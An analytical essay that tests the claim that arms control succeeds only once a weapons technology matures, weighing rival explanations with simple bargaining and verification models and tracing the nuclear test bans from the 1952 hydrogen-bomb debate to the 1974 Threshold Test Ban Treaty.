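# Does arms control succeed only once a weapons technology matures?

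## The claim, the reasons for it and the rival explanations

Arms control means agreed limits between rivals on making, testing, deploying or using a weapon. The modern practice began in 1868, when European powers met in St Petersburg and renounced small exploding bullets. It continued through the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907, the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, and the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Some limits keep a technology from spreading, some ban a weapon altogether, some cap the number each side may hold, and some restrict only its use in war. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, sort agreements along these lines and note that arms control is the exception when states compete over weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, also observe that states arm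 largely free of agreed limits, and they put military spending at about 2.2% of world output in 2016.

One common explanation for this rarity is the maturity claim, the view that limits succeed only after the weapon's technology has levelled off or reached a stalemate. The German political scientist Harald Müller argued in 1996 that as long as planners cannot fully assess what a new weapon might do, they will not give up the project for the sake of an agreement. Supporters of the claim usually point to the Cold War. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited defences against incoming missile warheads. In the same talks, they also froze the number of launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that fire missiles. Between 1963 and 1996, they and other states negotiated a series of bans on nuclear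 tests. Supporters argue that in each case governments accepted a limit once they had little left to gain from continuing without one.

Possible counterexamples include biological weapons, blinding lasers, and nuclear weapons in orbit or on the seabed, all of which Lamberth and Scharre count as regulated pre-emptively. The limits on these weapons may qualify as early limits, meaning limits agreed before a weapon has been widely deployed or used. The dispute matters in practice because some people now want limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, while those models are still improving. They are asking too soon if the maturity claim is right, but they may lose their chance by waiting if it is wrong.

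### Three meanings of maturity

People who say that a weapons technology must mature first may mean different things by "mature". They may mean that its performance has plateaued, so that further effort brings only small gains. They may mean that the two sides have reached a stalemate, in which neither expects further development to give it an advantage. Or they may mean that negotiators understand the weapon well enough to define it in a treaty and count it.

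These conditions need not arrive together. A technology can reach a plateau while one state is far ahead, which gives the leader a reason not to bargain its lead away. Two rivals can be at a stalemate while both improve their weapons fast, if the improvements cancel out. And a weapon can become countable long before it stops improving. Satellites can photograph a missile silo however much engineers change the missile inside it, so SALT I could cap launchers and still leave both superpowers free to fit several independently aimed warheads to each missile (MIRVs, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles).

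The idea of a stalemate has some historical support, though less than first appears. Gessert and Cover (1976), in *Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments*, a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, surveyed attempts at limitation since about 1850. They concluded that constraints come most readily when rivals are in rough military balance and share a sense of danger, though a few states accepted inferiority temporarily or for some higher purpose. But they also observed that new generations of weapons appeared about every ten to fifteen years, so such a balance could exist while technology steadily improved. Their survey therefore supports the stalemate explanation but provides little evidence that arms control depends on a plateau in technology.

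In *Mad Momentum Redux*, Miller and Arbatov trace Cold War nuclear arms control to the presence of two dominant powers, a roughly symmetrical balance between them, and a fairly simple line between nuclear and conventional weapons. That line has since blurred. Long-range precision missiles can carry either kind of warhead, and Russia has complained that the launchers for American missile interceptors in Romania and Poland look the same as launchers for cruise missiles. Under any treaty covering such systems, it would be hard to define and count the weapons, and hard for each party to verify that the others comply. So a class of weapons can become harder to count as its technology develops, which means that age alone does not make a weapon easy to put in a treaty.

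Familiarity with a weapon does not guarantee agreement on how to limit it. Between 1925 and 1932, a League of Nations commission tried to work out formulas for the relative effectiveness of different weapons, so that every state could cut its forces by a common percentage. Gessert and Cover report that it produced voluminous studies but no agreement. Diplomats then tried to ban "offensive" weapons and keep "defensive" ones, but could not agree which were which. The weapons in dispute included artillery and battleships, which armies and navies had known for generations.

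### Signing, keeping and preventing

The word "succeed" also has three possible meanings here. A limit succeeds in the weakest sense if states sign it, and in a stronger sense if they keep to it, including in a crisis or a war. It succeeds in the strongest sense if it stops states from building or using something they otherwise would have.

The maturity claim is plainly false if it is only about whether governments sign agreements. In 1899, before anyone had flown an aeroplane, governments signed a declaration against dropping explosives from balloons. Defenders of the claim must therefore mean that limits on immature weapons do not last or do not constrain what governments do. That is a reasonable claim, but the Cold War agreements must then pass the same test. A treaty that both sides kept because neither wanted the forbidden weapon prevented nothing, whether the weapon was new or old.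 To show that a treaty prevented something, a historian needs some evidence of what would have happened without it, such as a funded programme, a working prototype or a military service that asked for the weapon and did not get it.

Lamberth and Scharre treat success as a spectrum. Measures that do not restrain behaviour count as failures, most agreements fall in the middle, and even the strongest, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, have had violators. Some hold for a time and then break down, as the ABM Treaty did. A simple verdict of success or failure would not distinguish thirty years of compliance followed by withdrawal from a breach in the first month of a war.

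States also want different things from the same agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. Policymakers have usually pursued several at once, and the paper presents the Nixon administration's negotiation of the ABM Treaty as an example. The distinction matters when critics and defenders judge the same treaty, because an agreement may calm a rivalry without reducing the number of weapons, or slow a rival's most worrying programme while total spending goes up. Prevention is still the most useful common measure, because it depends only on whether the limited activity stopped and whether it would have stopped anyway.

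### Why maturity might help

Coe and Vaynman begin with a puzzle about arming that also applies to war. Arms are expensive, and rivals build them to improve their bargaining position. If the two sides could foresee how a race would end, they could agree on that outcome at the start and save the money. They often don't, partly because they disagree about how the race would end, and a mature technology could reduce that disagreement.

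Suppose, as a made-up example, that a lead in some weapon is worth 100 to whichever side gets it, and that racing costs each side 20. If each side thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, each expects 0.75 × 100 − 20 = 55 from the race. An agreement that splits the value equally gives each side only 50, so both refuse. No other split would work either, because each side needs at least 55 and there is only 100 to share. Now suppose that the technology matures and each side comes to put its chance of winning at 50%. Each then expects 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 from the race, so an equal split of 50 each leaves both better off.

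The example can be put as a rule. Write *p* and *q* for the chances that the two sides give themselves, *V* for the value of the lead and *c* for each side's cost of racing. Some split will satisfy both whenever

*p* + *q* ≤ 1 + 2*c*/*V*.

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 1.4, so the two parties can be too optimistic by a combined 40 percentage points and still find a deal.

The rule also shows that optimism on both sides blocks a deal, so uncertainty is not quite the obstacle described in the maturity claim. Two states that admit they have no idea who would win might each put their chances at 50%, and they could settle immediately. An immature technology hinders a deal when each side's scientists and generals believe their own side is about to make a breakthrough.

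A deal does not require a stalemate either, unless the parties insist on equal terms. If the prize is worth 100, each side would spend 20 on racing, and both agree that the leader has a 75% chance of winning, then the leader expects a net 55 from racing and the laggard expects 5. The leader will reject an equal split but accept 60, and the laggard does better with the remaining 40 than by racing. In practice, states have found unequal limits hard to defend at home, which may be why stalemates matter more in diplomacy than in this calculation.

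The value of the lead and the cost of racing also matter. If the lead is worth only 50, two sides that each see a 75% chance of winning expect 17.5 from racing and 25 from settling, so they settle despite their optimism. Raising the cost of racing from 20 to 30 has a similar effect. With the lead worth 100 again, each side expects 45 from racing and accepts 50. An early limit is therefore possible in principle when the two sides expect little gain from the weapon or a very high cost from the race.

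The case for maturity rests partly on beliefs about who will win, and partly on the need for treaty wording that still fits the weapon as its use develops. Lamberth and Scharre describe two rules that failed this test. Before the First World War, governments banned poison gas only when it came from projectiles, so Germany stayed within the letter of the ban when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. The law of the sea required submarines to surface, warn a merchant ship and take its crew aboard before sinking it. Germany tried to comply at first, but found that a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. In both cases the drafters correctly foresaw that the weapon would cause suffering but misjudged how forces would use it.

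The remaining reason is verification. States need time to build the tools to check on each other, above all national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and sensors that it can use without entering the other's territory. But this reason depends on when verification technology matures, which may be long before or long after the weapon's development levels off.

### Counting weapons while the technology moved

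SALT I prompted a good deal of writing about innovation, much of it pessimistic. Gelber (1974) wrote *Technical Innovation and Arms Control* soon after the agreements, when negotiators had set rough ceilings on the number of deployed weapons but were finding it much harder to limit their quality. Gelber identified several reasons for this. Each superpower was under pressure to improve its systems, feared a breakthrough that would make its existing forces useless, and had to guard against the other designing its way around the treaty. The last is a problem for arms controllers because a new agreement can itself be a reason for new research.

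In 1978 Christoph Bertram, then director of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, argued that negotiators should try to limit the military missions that weapons serve, because technical change kept making agreements about particular weapons out of date. A rule about missions would not need rewriting each time engineers found a new way to carry them out.

In 1985 the economist Thomas Schelling, who had helped to found arms control theory, thought that arms control had "gone off the tracks" since the early 1970s, as Cameron (2020) recounts in *What History Can Teach*. Washington and Moscow argued over numbers of weapons and neglected the characteristics that might tempt one side to strike first, such as accuracy, speed of delivery and the number of warheads available for each target. Both sides could therefore keep to the agreed limits and still make the balance more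 dangerous.

These writers show that limiting the number of weapons does not stop competition in their quality. They are sometimes read as supporting the maturity claim, but this does not imply that negotiators must wait for that competition to end. If anything, Schelling's complaint suggests that negotiators should not wait, since he wanted the talks to cover the technology they had left out.

Cameron offers a different reason for the omission. He argues that American governments kept improving their nuclear forces partly to reassure allies that the United States would still defend them and partly to win over sceptics at home, and that these improvements helped make the agreements politically possible. If he is right, the negotiators let the race in technology continue partly to secure a deal, and not simply because they failed to notice it.

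### The case against waiting

The British scholar David Collingridge set out the opposite worry, later named the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change its course easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries, budgets and habits have grown up around it, and change has become slow and expensive. The maturity claim rests on the early lack of knowledge and tends to leave out the later difficulty of change.

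Early regulators can miss the harm that matters, as the gas and submarine rules illustrate. They can also forbid something that turns out to have a humane use, as with the 1899 ban on expanding bullets. Lamberth and Scharre point out that police forces now use these bullets widely because they are less likely to pass through a target and hit a bystander.

The best-known source for the second half is Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, who spoke in 1967 of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry. Miller and Arbatov quote him as saying that a weapon that works well attracts pressure from many directions to buy and deploy it far beyond any prudent level. Landmines and cluster munitions show how such momentum hinders later attempts at control. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts 2015) dates the campaigns against both to the late 1960s and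 early 1970s. The campaigns eventually produced treaties banning each weapon, but the United States, Russia and China, which had invested most heavily, have been especially resistant, even though the weapons were mature and their effects well understood.

Watts also finds that weapons states have not yet deployed have been somewhat easier to regulate. Lamberth and Scharre suggest this is because armed forces do not yet rely on them for defence. But Watts calls the link between non-deployment and regulation tenuous. States seldom develop weapons that obviously violate the law of war, so some undeployed weapons may have been easy to ban because no state was going to deploy them.

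Drafters can soften the dilemma by giving an agreement a short term, or by providing for review and withdrawal, so that states are not bound permanently by a guess. They can also define a banned weapon by its purpose. The protocol on blinding lasers, for example, forbids lasers designed to blind and sets no limit on power. Such provisions weaken the argument that uncertainty must defeat an early limit, but powerful states may still refuse to accept one.

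### Usefulness

The oldest rival to the maturity claim is that the more effective a weapon is, the less likely states are to restrict it. M. W. Royse, who published a study of aerial bombardment and the laws of war in 1928, made this argument. On this account, states give up weapons they can do without, regardless of how old the technology is.

Watts reaches much the same view from a longer record, and suggests that effectiveness may be the most important factor. He distinguishes weapons that give access to an enemy who was previously out of reach, as aircraft and submarines did, from weapons that promise to win the war outright, as nuclear weapons did in 1945. States have rarely given up either kind. Incendiary weapons, which reach soldiers inside fortifications, remain lawful against combatants despite decades of campaigning and the terrible injuries they cause. Chemical weapons, by contrast,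 proved less decisive than their first users had hoped, and states agreed to restrict and later ban them. Lamberth and Scharre draw the same contrast, noting that states have outlawed gas rather than nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible but also far more useful politically.

A weakness of this argument is that it is easy to infer a weapon's usefulness from whether it was banned. If states ban a weapon, an observer can always say that they cannot have wanted it much. Avoiding this circular reasoning requires evidence of what officials and officers thought before the ban. Gas poses a further problem because armies learned its limits by using it on a huge scale, so the same experience that revealed its modest value also made it a well-understood weapon. Both Royse and the defenders of the maturity claim can therefore cite what followed as support.

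### Inspection and secrecy

Coe and Vaynman reject the usual answer to their puzzle, that states do not trust each other, because enough inspection makes trust unnecessary. Arming is not inherently hard to see, and a state that wants to prove its good faith can open its territory to inspectors. But a visit to confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also reveal how to attack the base. A workable agreement therefore needs inspections that are good enough to catch a cheat without exposing so much that the inspected state becomes easier to defeat.

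They set this out in a formal model with one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. Take first an agreement without inspectors, in which the monitoring state relies on its own intelligence. In slightly simplified notation, such an agreement can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A secret programme costs *k* each period and succeeds with probability λ, and success brings a gain *G* compared with what the cheat would get if the agreement collapsed. The left-hand side is what the cheat stands to lose. *S* is the value the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and it is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheat forfeits *S* if the programme succeeds, because the new weapons then become visible, or if the programme fails and the other side detects it anyway, which happens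 with probability τ. The discount factor δ appears because both the gain and the punishment come later.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the condition. If there is no discounting (δ = 1), and λ is 0.1, *k* is 1, *G* is 60 and *S* is 20, the temptation is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5 and the expected penalty is 2 + 18τ. The agreement then holds if τ is at least one-sixth. If satellites and spies give the monitoring state at least that chance of catching a violation in each period, it needs no inspectors. If they give it less, the arming state has to allow inspections, and the second requirement also applies. If that openness would shift the military balance too far, the monitoring state would gain more from exploiting what it had learned than from keeping the agreement, and no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

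Technological maturity is not a term in this condition. It can matter indirectly, because a technology that might deliver a sudden, decisive gain makes *G* large, which requires better detection. But the condition can fail for a mature weapon hidden among sensitive sites and hold for a new one that is easy to see from outside.

Coe and Vaynman support the model with three sets of cases, which together account for almost 40% of all arming worldwide in the past two centuries. One is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In their account, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the information to try to overthrow him, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections that Iraq did allow could not convince the world that its weapons programmes had ended, and the remaining doubt contributed to the 2003 invasion. They also find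 that most Cold War agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor from outside. The two governments accepted inspections where both judged the risk of exposure to be fairly mild.

### Civilian look-alikes

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extend this reasoning by identifying two properties of a technology that affect how bad the problem is. A technology is distinguishable if an observer can tell its military form from its civilian one, as with a battleship and a cargo vessel. It is integrated if it has many uses across the armed forces and the civilian economy. A state needs closer inspection to detect cheating when a technology is hard to distinguish, and inspectors learn more that has nothing to do with the treaty when it is highly integrated. Where both conditions hold, they expect a "dead zone" in which agreements fail.

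Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies, some of them twice because their properties changed over time, which gave 29 episodes. Five fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only one produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which they regard as badly flawed because nobody can verify it. Sixteen episodes involved technologies that were widely used but easy to tell apart. In eight of these, states made agreements that relied entirely on their own intelligence to check compliance.

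Their account of rockets and satellites suggests that maturity can make a weapon easier or harder to limit, depending on how the technology changes. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and wanted extensive inspections, because Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles had moved into hardened silos while space rockets had grown larger and stayed on open pads, so the Americans no longer needed inspectors to tell them apart. Satellite technology became harder to limit as it developed. Early satellites had narrow and recognisable purposes, but later spacecraft could do many jobs, and a craft able to dock with a satellite for repairs could also wreck it. Successive talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

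The coding calls for some caution because only two episodes fall in the most favourable group and the treatment of the Biological Weapons Convention depends on how success is graded. States signed the convention, which counts against the theory, but they could not check compliance and the Soviet Union violated it, which fits the theory well. Vaynman and Volpe themselves claim only that technology constrains agreements when other things are equal. They also note that states have struggled to limit some capabilities they understood well, which any defender of the maturity claim has to explain. They are pessimistic about AI, which they expect to land in the dead zone and stay there even after its uses become clearer.

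### Hostility

The strategist Colin Gray rejected explanations based on the weapons themselves. In *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), he argued that states arm against each other because of their political quarrels. While the quarrels last, states will not give up anything important, and once the quarrels fade they no longer need a treaty. Keith Payne's foreword to *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) quotes a quip to the same effect, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) restates the argument as a paradox, that arms control works best when states need it least. Britain and France could sign a treaty with the United States tomorrow, and it would achieve nothing. Trachtenberg applies the same logic to Russia and China, arguing that their military build-ups serve aims they will not trade away for stability.

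Payne, Dodge and Trachtenberg all write for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute that has long been sceptical of arms control, and their examples lean heavily towards Soviet and Russian violations. But their underlying idea also has support from less committed writers. Gessert and Cover judged that political factors had been more powerful and persistent than technical ones throughout the history they surveyed. In the bargaining example, hostility raises *V*, the value of a lead, which leaves less room for a deal.

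One objection is that the superpowers signed agreements while they were enemies. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control has been possible both when relations were tense and when they were better. Cameron goes further and argues that Washington and Moscow shared interests even as rivals, since both feared the spread of nuclear weapons to other states and wanted to keep their dominant position. A defender of Gray can reply that the treaties of 1972 came during détente, a period of reduced tension. That reply is fair only if there is evidence besides the treaties themselves that hostility had eased.

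A related explanation is domestic politics. According to New Books Network's (2026) summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, creates uncertainty that can make an agreement between adversaries possible. If so, the timing of a treaty may depend more on domestic politics than on the maturity of the technology.

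### Telling the explanations apart

The historical cases can test these views only if each rules something out.

| Explanation | When a limit should hold | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity claim | After a plateau or stalemate, or once negotiators can define and count the weapon | States keep an early limit on a weapon that at least one of them was seriously developing |
| Royse: low usefulness | Whenever armed forces expect little from the weapon, at any stage of its development | Rivals keep a limit on a weapon that both valued highly |
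| Coe and Vaynman: checking against secrecy | Where each side can check the other without learning much else | A limit fails although checking was easy and exposed nothing, or lasts although nobody could check it |
| Vaynman and Volpe: distinguishability and integration | Where military versions look different from civilian ones, or the technology has few uses | Rivals keep a limit on a technology that is both hard to tell apart and in use everywhere |
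| Gray: political hostility | After the quarrel between the parties has eased | Rivals keep a costly limit that they agreed while relations were bad |

Many cases will fit several rows at once. A ban on a crude weapon that no general wanted technically contradicts the maturity claim, but Royse would have predicted it, and it gives little reason to think that states will limit a technology generals do want. The informative cases are those for which the explanations predict different outcomes. An early limit on a weapon with a funded programme and keen supporters would be strong evidence against the maturity claim. If rivals refused to limit a stable technology in which they were evenly matched and which they could easily count, that would also be strong evidence against the claim, because it would show that maturity is not enough.

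Each case therefore raises the same questions: how developed was the technology, how useful did states think it was, could they check compliance, and did the limit hold? The answers to the first two have to come from what officials believed at the time, not from hindsight, because a weapon that nobody built after a ban decades later looks like one that nobody had wanted.

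## The nuclear test bans, 1958 to 1996

Most modern nuclear warheads work in two stages. Chemical explosives squeeze a hollow shell of plutonium, the primary, until a fission chain reaction starts, and a little hydrogen gas inside the shell fuses and speeds up the reaction. Radiation from the primary then compresses a second component, the secondary, which supplies most of the energy. No Cold War laboratory could reproduce the pressures and temperatures involved, so designers exploded their weapons to find out whether they worked. They measured the yield, or total energy released, in kilotons (each the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT), and checked whether the primary had been strong enough to drive the secondary. They used the results to correct their computer models, which relied on approximations wherever the physics was too hard to calculate.

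A test ban hinders work on new designs more than upkeep of existing ones because the existing designs have already worked. A state can take sample warheads apart, replace ageing parts with close copies, and fire the chemical explosives around a harmless substitute for the plutonium. A new design may fall outside the range in which past tests have corrected the computer models. But some new weapons need no test. The United States dropped a simple uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having exploded one of that type before. A test ban therefore hampers a state trying to build compact two-stage warheads much more than one trying to build a first crude bomb.

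### The hydrogen-bomb test of 1952

The first serious chance to stop a nuclear test came before anyone had exploded a hydrogen bomb. In 1949 a committee of scientists under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government against developing the weapon, and noted that experiments short of an actual test would reveal little about whether a given design would work. President Truman went ahead with development anyway in January 1950. Two years later, as the first test approached, Oppenheimer was chairing a State Department panel on disarmament. Its members included Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research in the Second World War, and Allen Dulles of the CIA.

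According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush suggested on 6 May that the United States could promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. The Soviet Union would not have to admit inspectors, because an explosion measured in megatons would be very hard to hide and the United States would soon learn of any violation. Bush offered the idea only as an illustration, but it avoided a problem the panel had encountered in discussing a general "standstill" in armaments. Paul Nitze, who directed policy planning at the State Department, thought a general standstill nearly impossible because the two sides would have to agree on definitions and on what counted as parity in matters such as replacements and training. A ban on hydrogen bomb tests required little agreement of that kind.

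John Ferguson, Nitze's deputy, objected that the proposal would undercut the American position at the United Nations. Washington was insisting on disclosure and inspection before disarmament, and a pledge without inspectors would suggest that neither was essential.

By September the panel was urging the government to postpone the test. It argued that testing on 1 November, three days before a presidential election, would commit a president who had not yet taken office. The test would also push Soviet scientists to work harder and give them radioactive debris to analyse. Once the United States had tested, it could no longer offer to match a Soviet promise not to test. Waiting seemed to carry little risk, since the American stock of fission bombs was growing and the device was an experiment weighing about 80 tons. Even if the test succeeded, the government expected to need about eighteen months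 before it could add hydrogen bombs to the stockpile.

Few officials with the power to act on the proposal supported it. American troops were fighting in Korea, the Soviet Union had tested a fission bomb in 1949, and officials feared that Soviet scientists might build a hydrogen bomb first. Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett wanted to drop the idea and destroy any papers about it. Some scientists wanted to test sooner. In a memorandum quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had proposed November 1952, while Edward Teller demanded a date four to six months earlier. The test went ahead on schedule, with a yield of about 10 megatons.

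Historians disagree about what restraint would have achieved. In Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York defended the scientists' 1949 advice. He thought that following it would almost certainly not have led to disaster, partly because Soviet designers would probably have taken longer without an American explosion to show them a better way. An essay in The New York Review of Books finds no evidence that Stalin or his scientists hesitated to pursue the hydrogen bomb. But Washington never offered Stalin a ban on testing it, so nobody knows whether he would have accepted one.

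The episode fits the maturity claim, since a government refused to limit a weapon whose potential it did not yet know. It fits Royse's view equally well, because officials thought the weapon might be decisive. It counts against the idea that easy checking is enough for an agreement, because both sides could have monitored this limit from outside, without exposing anything, and the United States still preferred to test.

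### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Fallout made testing a public issue. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with more than twice its predicted force and scattered radioactive ash over Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. On 2 April India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a standstill on tests. The Eisenhower administration studied the idea and decided against it in June.

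US officials were still divided in 1958, when a working group could not agree whether ending nuclear tests would leave the United States militarily better or worse off, according to State Department records. Its members thought the damage to the weapons laboratories would depend on how long the pause lasted and whether the staff believed it was permanent. Eisenhower nevertheless offered to suspend tests while negotiators worked on a treaty, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing by early November.

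By then the United States had carried out 194 tests, the Soviet Union 83 and Britain 21. Designers still had much to learn. The Soviet Union had first tested a true two-stage weapon only in 1955, and both superpowers were trying to make warheads small enough for the new long-range missiles. Both countries rushed to finish what they could before the pause, so 1958 became the busiest year of testing so far.

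The moratorium rested on separate public declarations, with no treaty, no inspectors and no agreed end date. During the pause, American scientists ran a few dozen experiments, each releasing less fission energy than a pound of explosive, mainly to check that warheads would not go off in an accident. Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer felt bound by the moratorium, though he promised notice before any new test. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

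The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out 59 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at 50 megatons. According to Time's *the atom decision to test*, the Soviets developed better fission triggers for hydrogen bombs than the Americans had, and had also worked on a rocket to destroy incoming missiles. President Kennedy resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet test and atmospheric tests the following April.

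This is better evidence for the maturity claim than the 1952 episode. States accepted a limit while the technology was advancing quickly, and the Soviet Union broke it after less than three years because it wanted to learn from new tests. Poor verification cannot explain the collapse, since Moscow announced its decision and the explosions were obvious. The moratorium also had no penalty or procedure to deter states from leaving. By late November, Moscow had accepted an American proposal to resume the test-ban talks in Geneva, according to a memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*.

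### What seismology could verify

Negotiators in Geneva could not treat all tests alike, because some were much easier to detect than others. Aircraft can collect radioactive debris from explosions in the air, and underwater microphones can pick up explosions at sea from great distances. In March 1961 James Fisk estimated a 60 to 90 per cent chance of detecting an underwater test of 0.2 to 0.4 kilotons near the Soviet Union or China (*Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*). He also expected a substantial ability to detect 5-kiloton explosions at altitudes of roughly 30 to 105 kilometres if VELA, a Pentagon research programme, met its targets over the next three years.

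Underground tests were harder. The main evidence is seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. Seismologists relate the magnitude *m* of an explosion to its yield *Y* in kilotons by a formula of roughly this form:

*m* = *c* + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*.

The constant *c* depends on the rock. It is about 4.45 for the hard, cold rock of the main Soviet site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, so a one-kiloton test there registers at about magnitude 4.45 and a ten-kiloton test at about 5.2. Thousands of earthquakes worldwide reach magnitude 4.45 each year.

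A good seismic recording may distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, while an earthquake slides rock along a fault, so the first movement is a push at some stations and a pull at others. Any event deeper than drilling can reach must be natural. But small events leave weak signals, and background noise can hide the first movement. In 1958 experts from both sides proposed a worldwide network of about 180 monitoring posts, some on ships, which they thought could identify explosions down to about 5 kilotons. New American tests that autumn produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so many more earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions.

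A state could also try to muffle a test by firing it in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. When American scientists tried this in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, the cavity weakened the signal about seventyfold. That lowers the magnitude by log₁₀ 70, or about 1.85, so a one-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk would measure about 2.6 instead of 4.45.

### Three inspections or seven

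Inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious event and look for fresh drilling or radioactive gas, but visits also created opportunities for espionage. Early in 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and Washington asked for seven, down from about twenty. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told Soviet officials a few would be enough, but Dean remembered naming eight to ten. Both sides' numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and, as the analysis in War on the Rocks points out, neither came from seismology.

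In an example with invented figures, seismologists cannot explain 70 events in a year, and inspectors choose among them at random. If one of the events is a secret test, three visits have a 4% chance of finding it and seven have a 10% chance. If ten are secret tests, three visits have about a 37% chance of finding at least one and seven have about a 68% chance. The dispute over the number of visits therefore mattered most for detecting a whole programme of secret tests, which a state would probably need to develop a new warhead.

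The technology that had to mature for this agreement was seismology. Better instruments could have narrowed the gap as much as bargaining. If seismologists had been able to explain all but 20 of the events, three visits would have had a 15% chance of finding a single test, compared with 10% for seven visits among 70 events.

The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so a compromise of five inspections a year would not have settled everything. In the summer of 1963 they left out underground tests and agreed to ban all others.

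### The 1963 treaty and the move underground

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed underground tests as long as radioactive debris did not spread beyond the testing state's borders. Each party relied on national technical means to check the others' compliance.

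By the end of 1962 the United States had conducted about 300 tests and the Soviet Union 221, with nearly all of the Soviet tests above ground. The table gives the annual counts before and after the treaty. Tallies differ slightly because compilers have different ways of counting devices fired together.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
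| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 |
| 1965 | 38 | 14 |
| 1966 | 48 | 18 |
| 1967 | 42 | 17 |
| 1968 | 56 | 17 |

Testing never returned to the peak of 1962, but it became more frequent than in the 1950s. The United States averaged about 24 tests a year from 1951 to 1958 and 39 a year from 1964 to 1973. The Soviet average rose from about 10 to 17. The American military chiefs had made a vigorous underground programme a condition of their support for the treaty.

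The treaty barred its parties from exploding weapons at high altitude to study the effects on radars and incoming warheads. It also limited very large tests, because few places on Earth could contain them underground. But designers still used underground tests to study how the primary and secondary worked and to develop the small warheads for MIRVed missiles. France and China stayed out of the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

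The treaty succeeded as a limit on where states tested. The three original parties never resumed deliberate atmospheric testing, although debris from some underground tests leaked across borders. The two superpowers had conducted more than a hundred atmospheric tests between them in 1962, so the treaty stopped a very recent practice. They agreed to it less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, while weapons design was still advancing quickly.

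Defenders of the maturity claim can answer, largely correctly, that the treaty did not limit weapons development, because testing could continue underground. This means states can accept a lasting limit on part of a fast-moving technology if they have another way to get most of what they want. Public anger over fallout gave leaders a reason to stop testing in the open. Once testing moved underground, much of that pressure disappeared, and a complete ban took another 33 years.

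### The 150-kiloton limit

On 3 July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. By the end of 1973 the United States had conducted about 736 tests and the Soviet Union about 395. The limit took effect on 31 March 1976, which gave both sides 21 months to finish larger tests.

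The treaty's yield limit did little to constrain designers. More accurate missiles had reduced the need for very large warheads, and many new warheads had yields below or not far above the limit. For a more powerful weapon, designers could test the primary in full, test the secondary at reduced yield and calculate how the weapon would perform at full yield. The treaty also did not restrict the number of tests. The Soviet Union conducted 31 in 1978 and 31 in 1979, more than in any other year after 1962.

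In an article listed in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, Michael Krepon recalls that the treaty stalled in the US Senate during the Reagan years because of arguments over Soviet cheating. The formula above helps explain why verification was disputed. A test of exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of about 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18 = 6.1. The hotter rock under Nevada absorbs more seismic energy, so the constant there is closer to 4.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada figure to the Soviet test would estimate about 440 kilotons and report a gross violation of the treaty.

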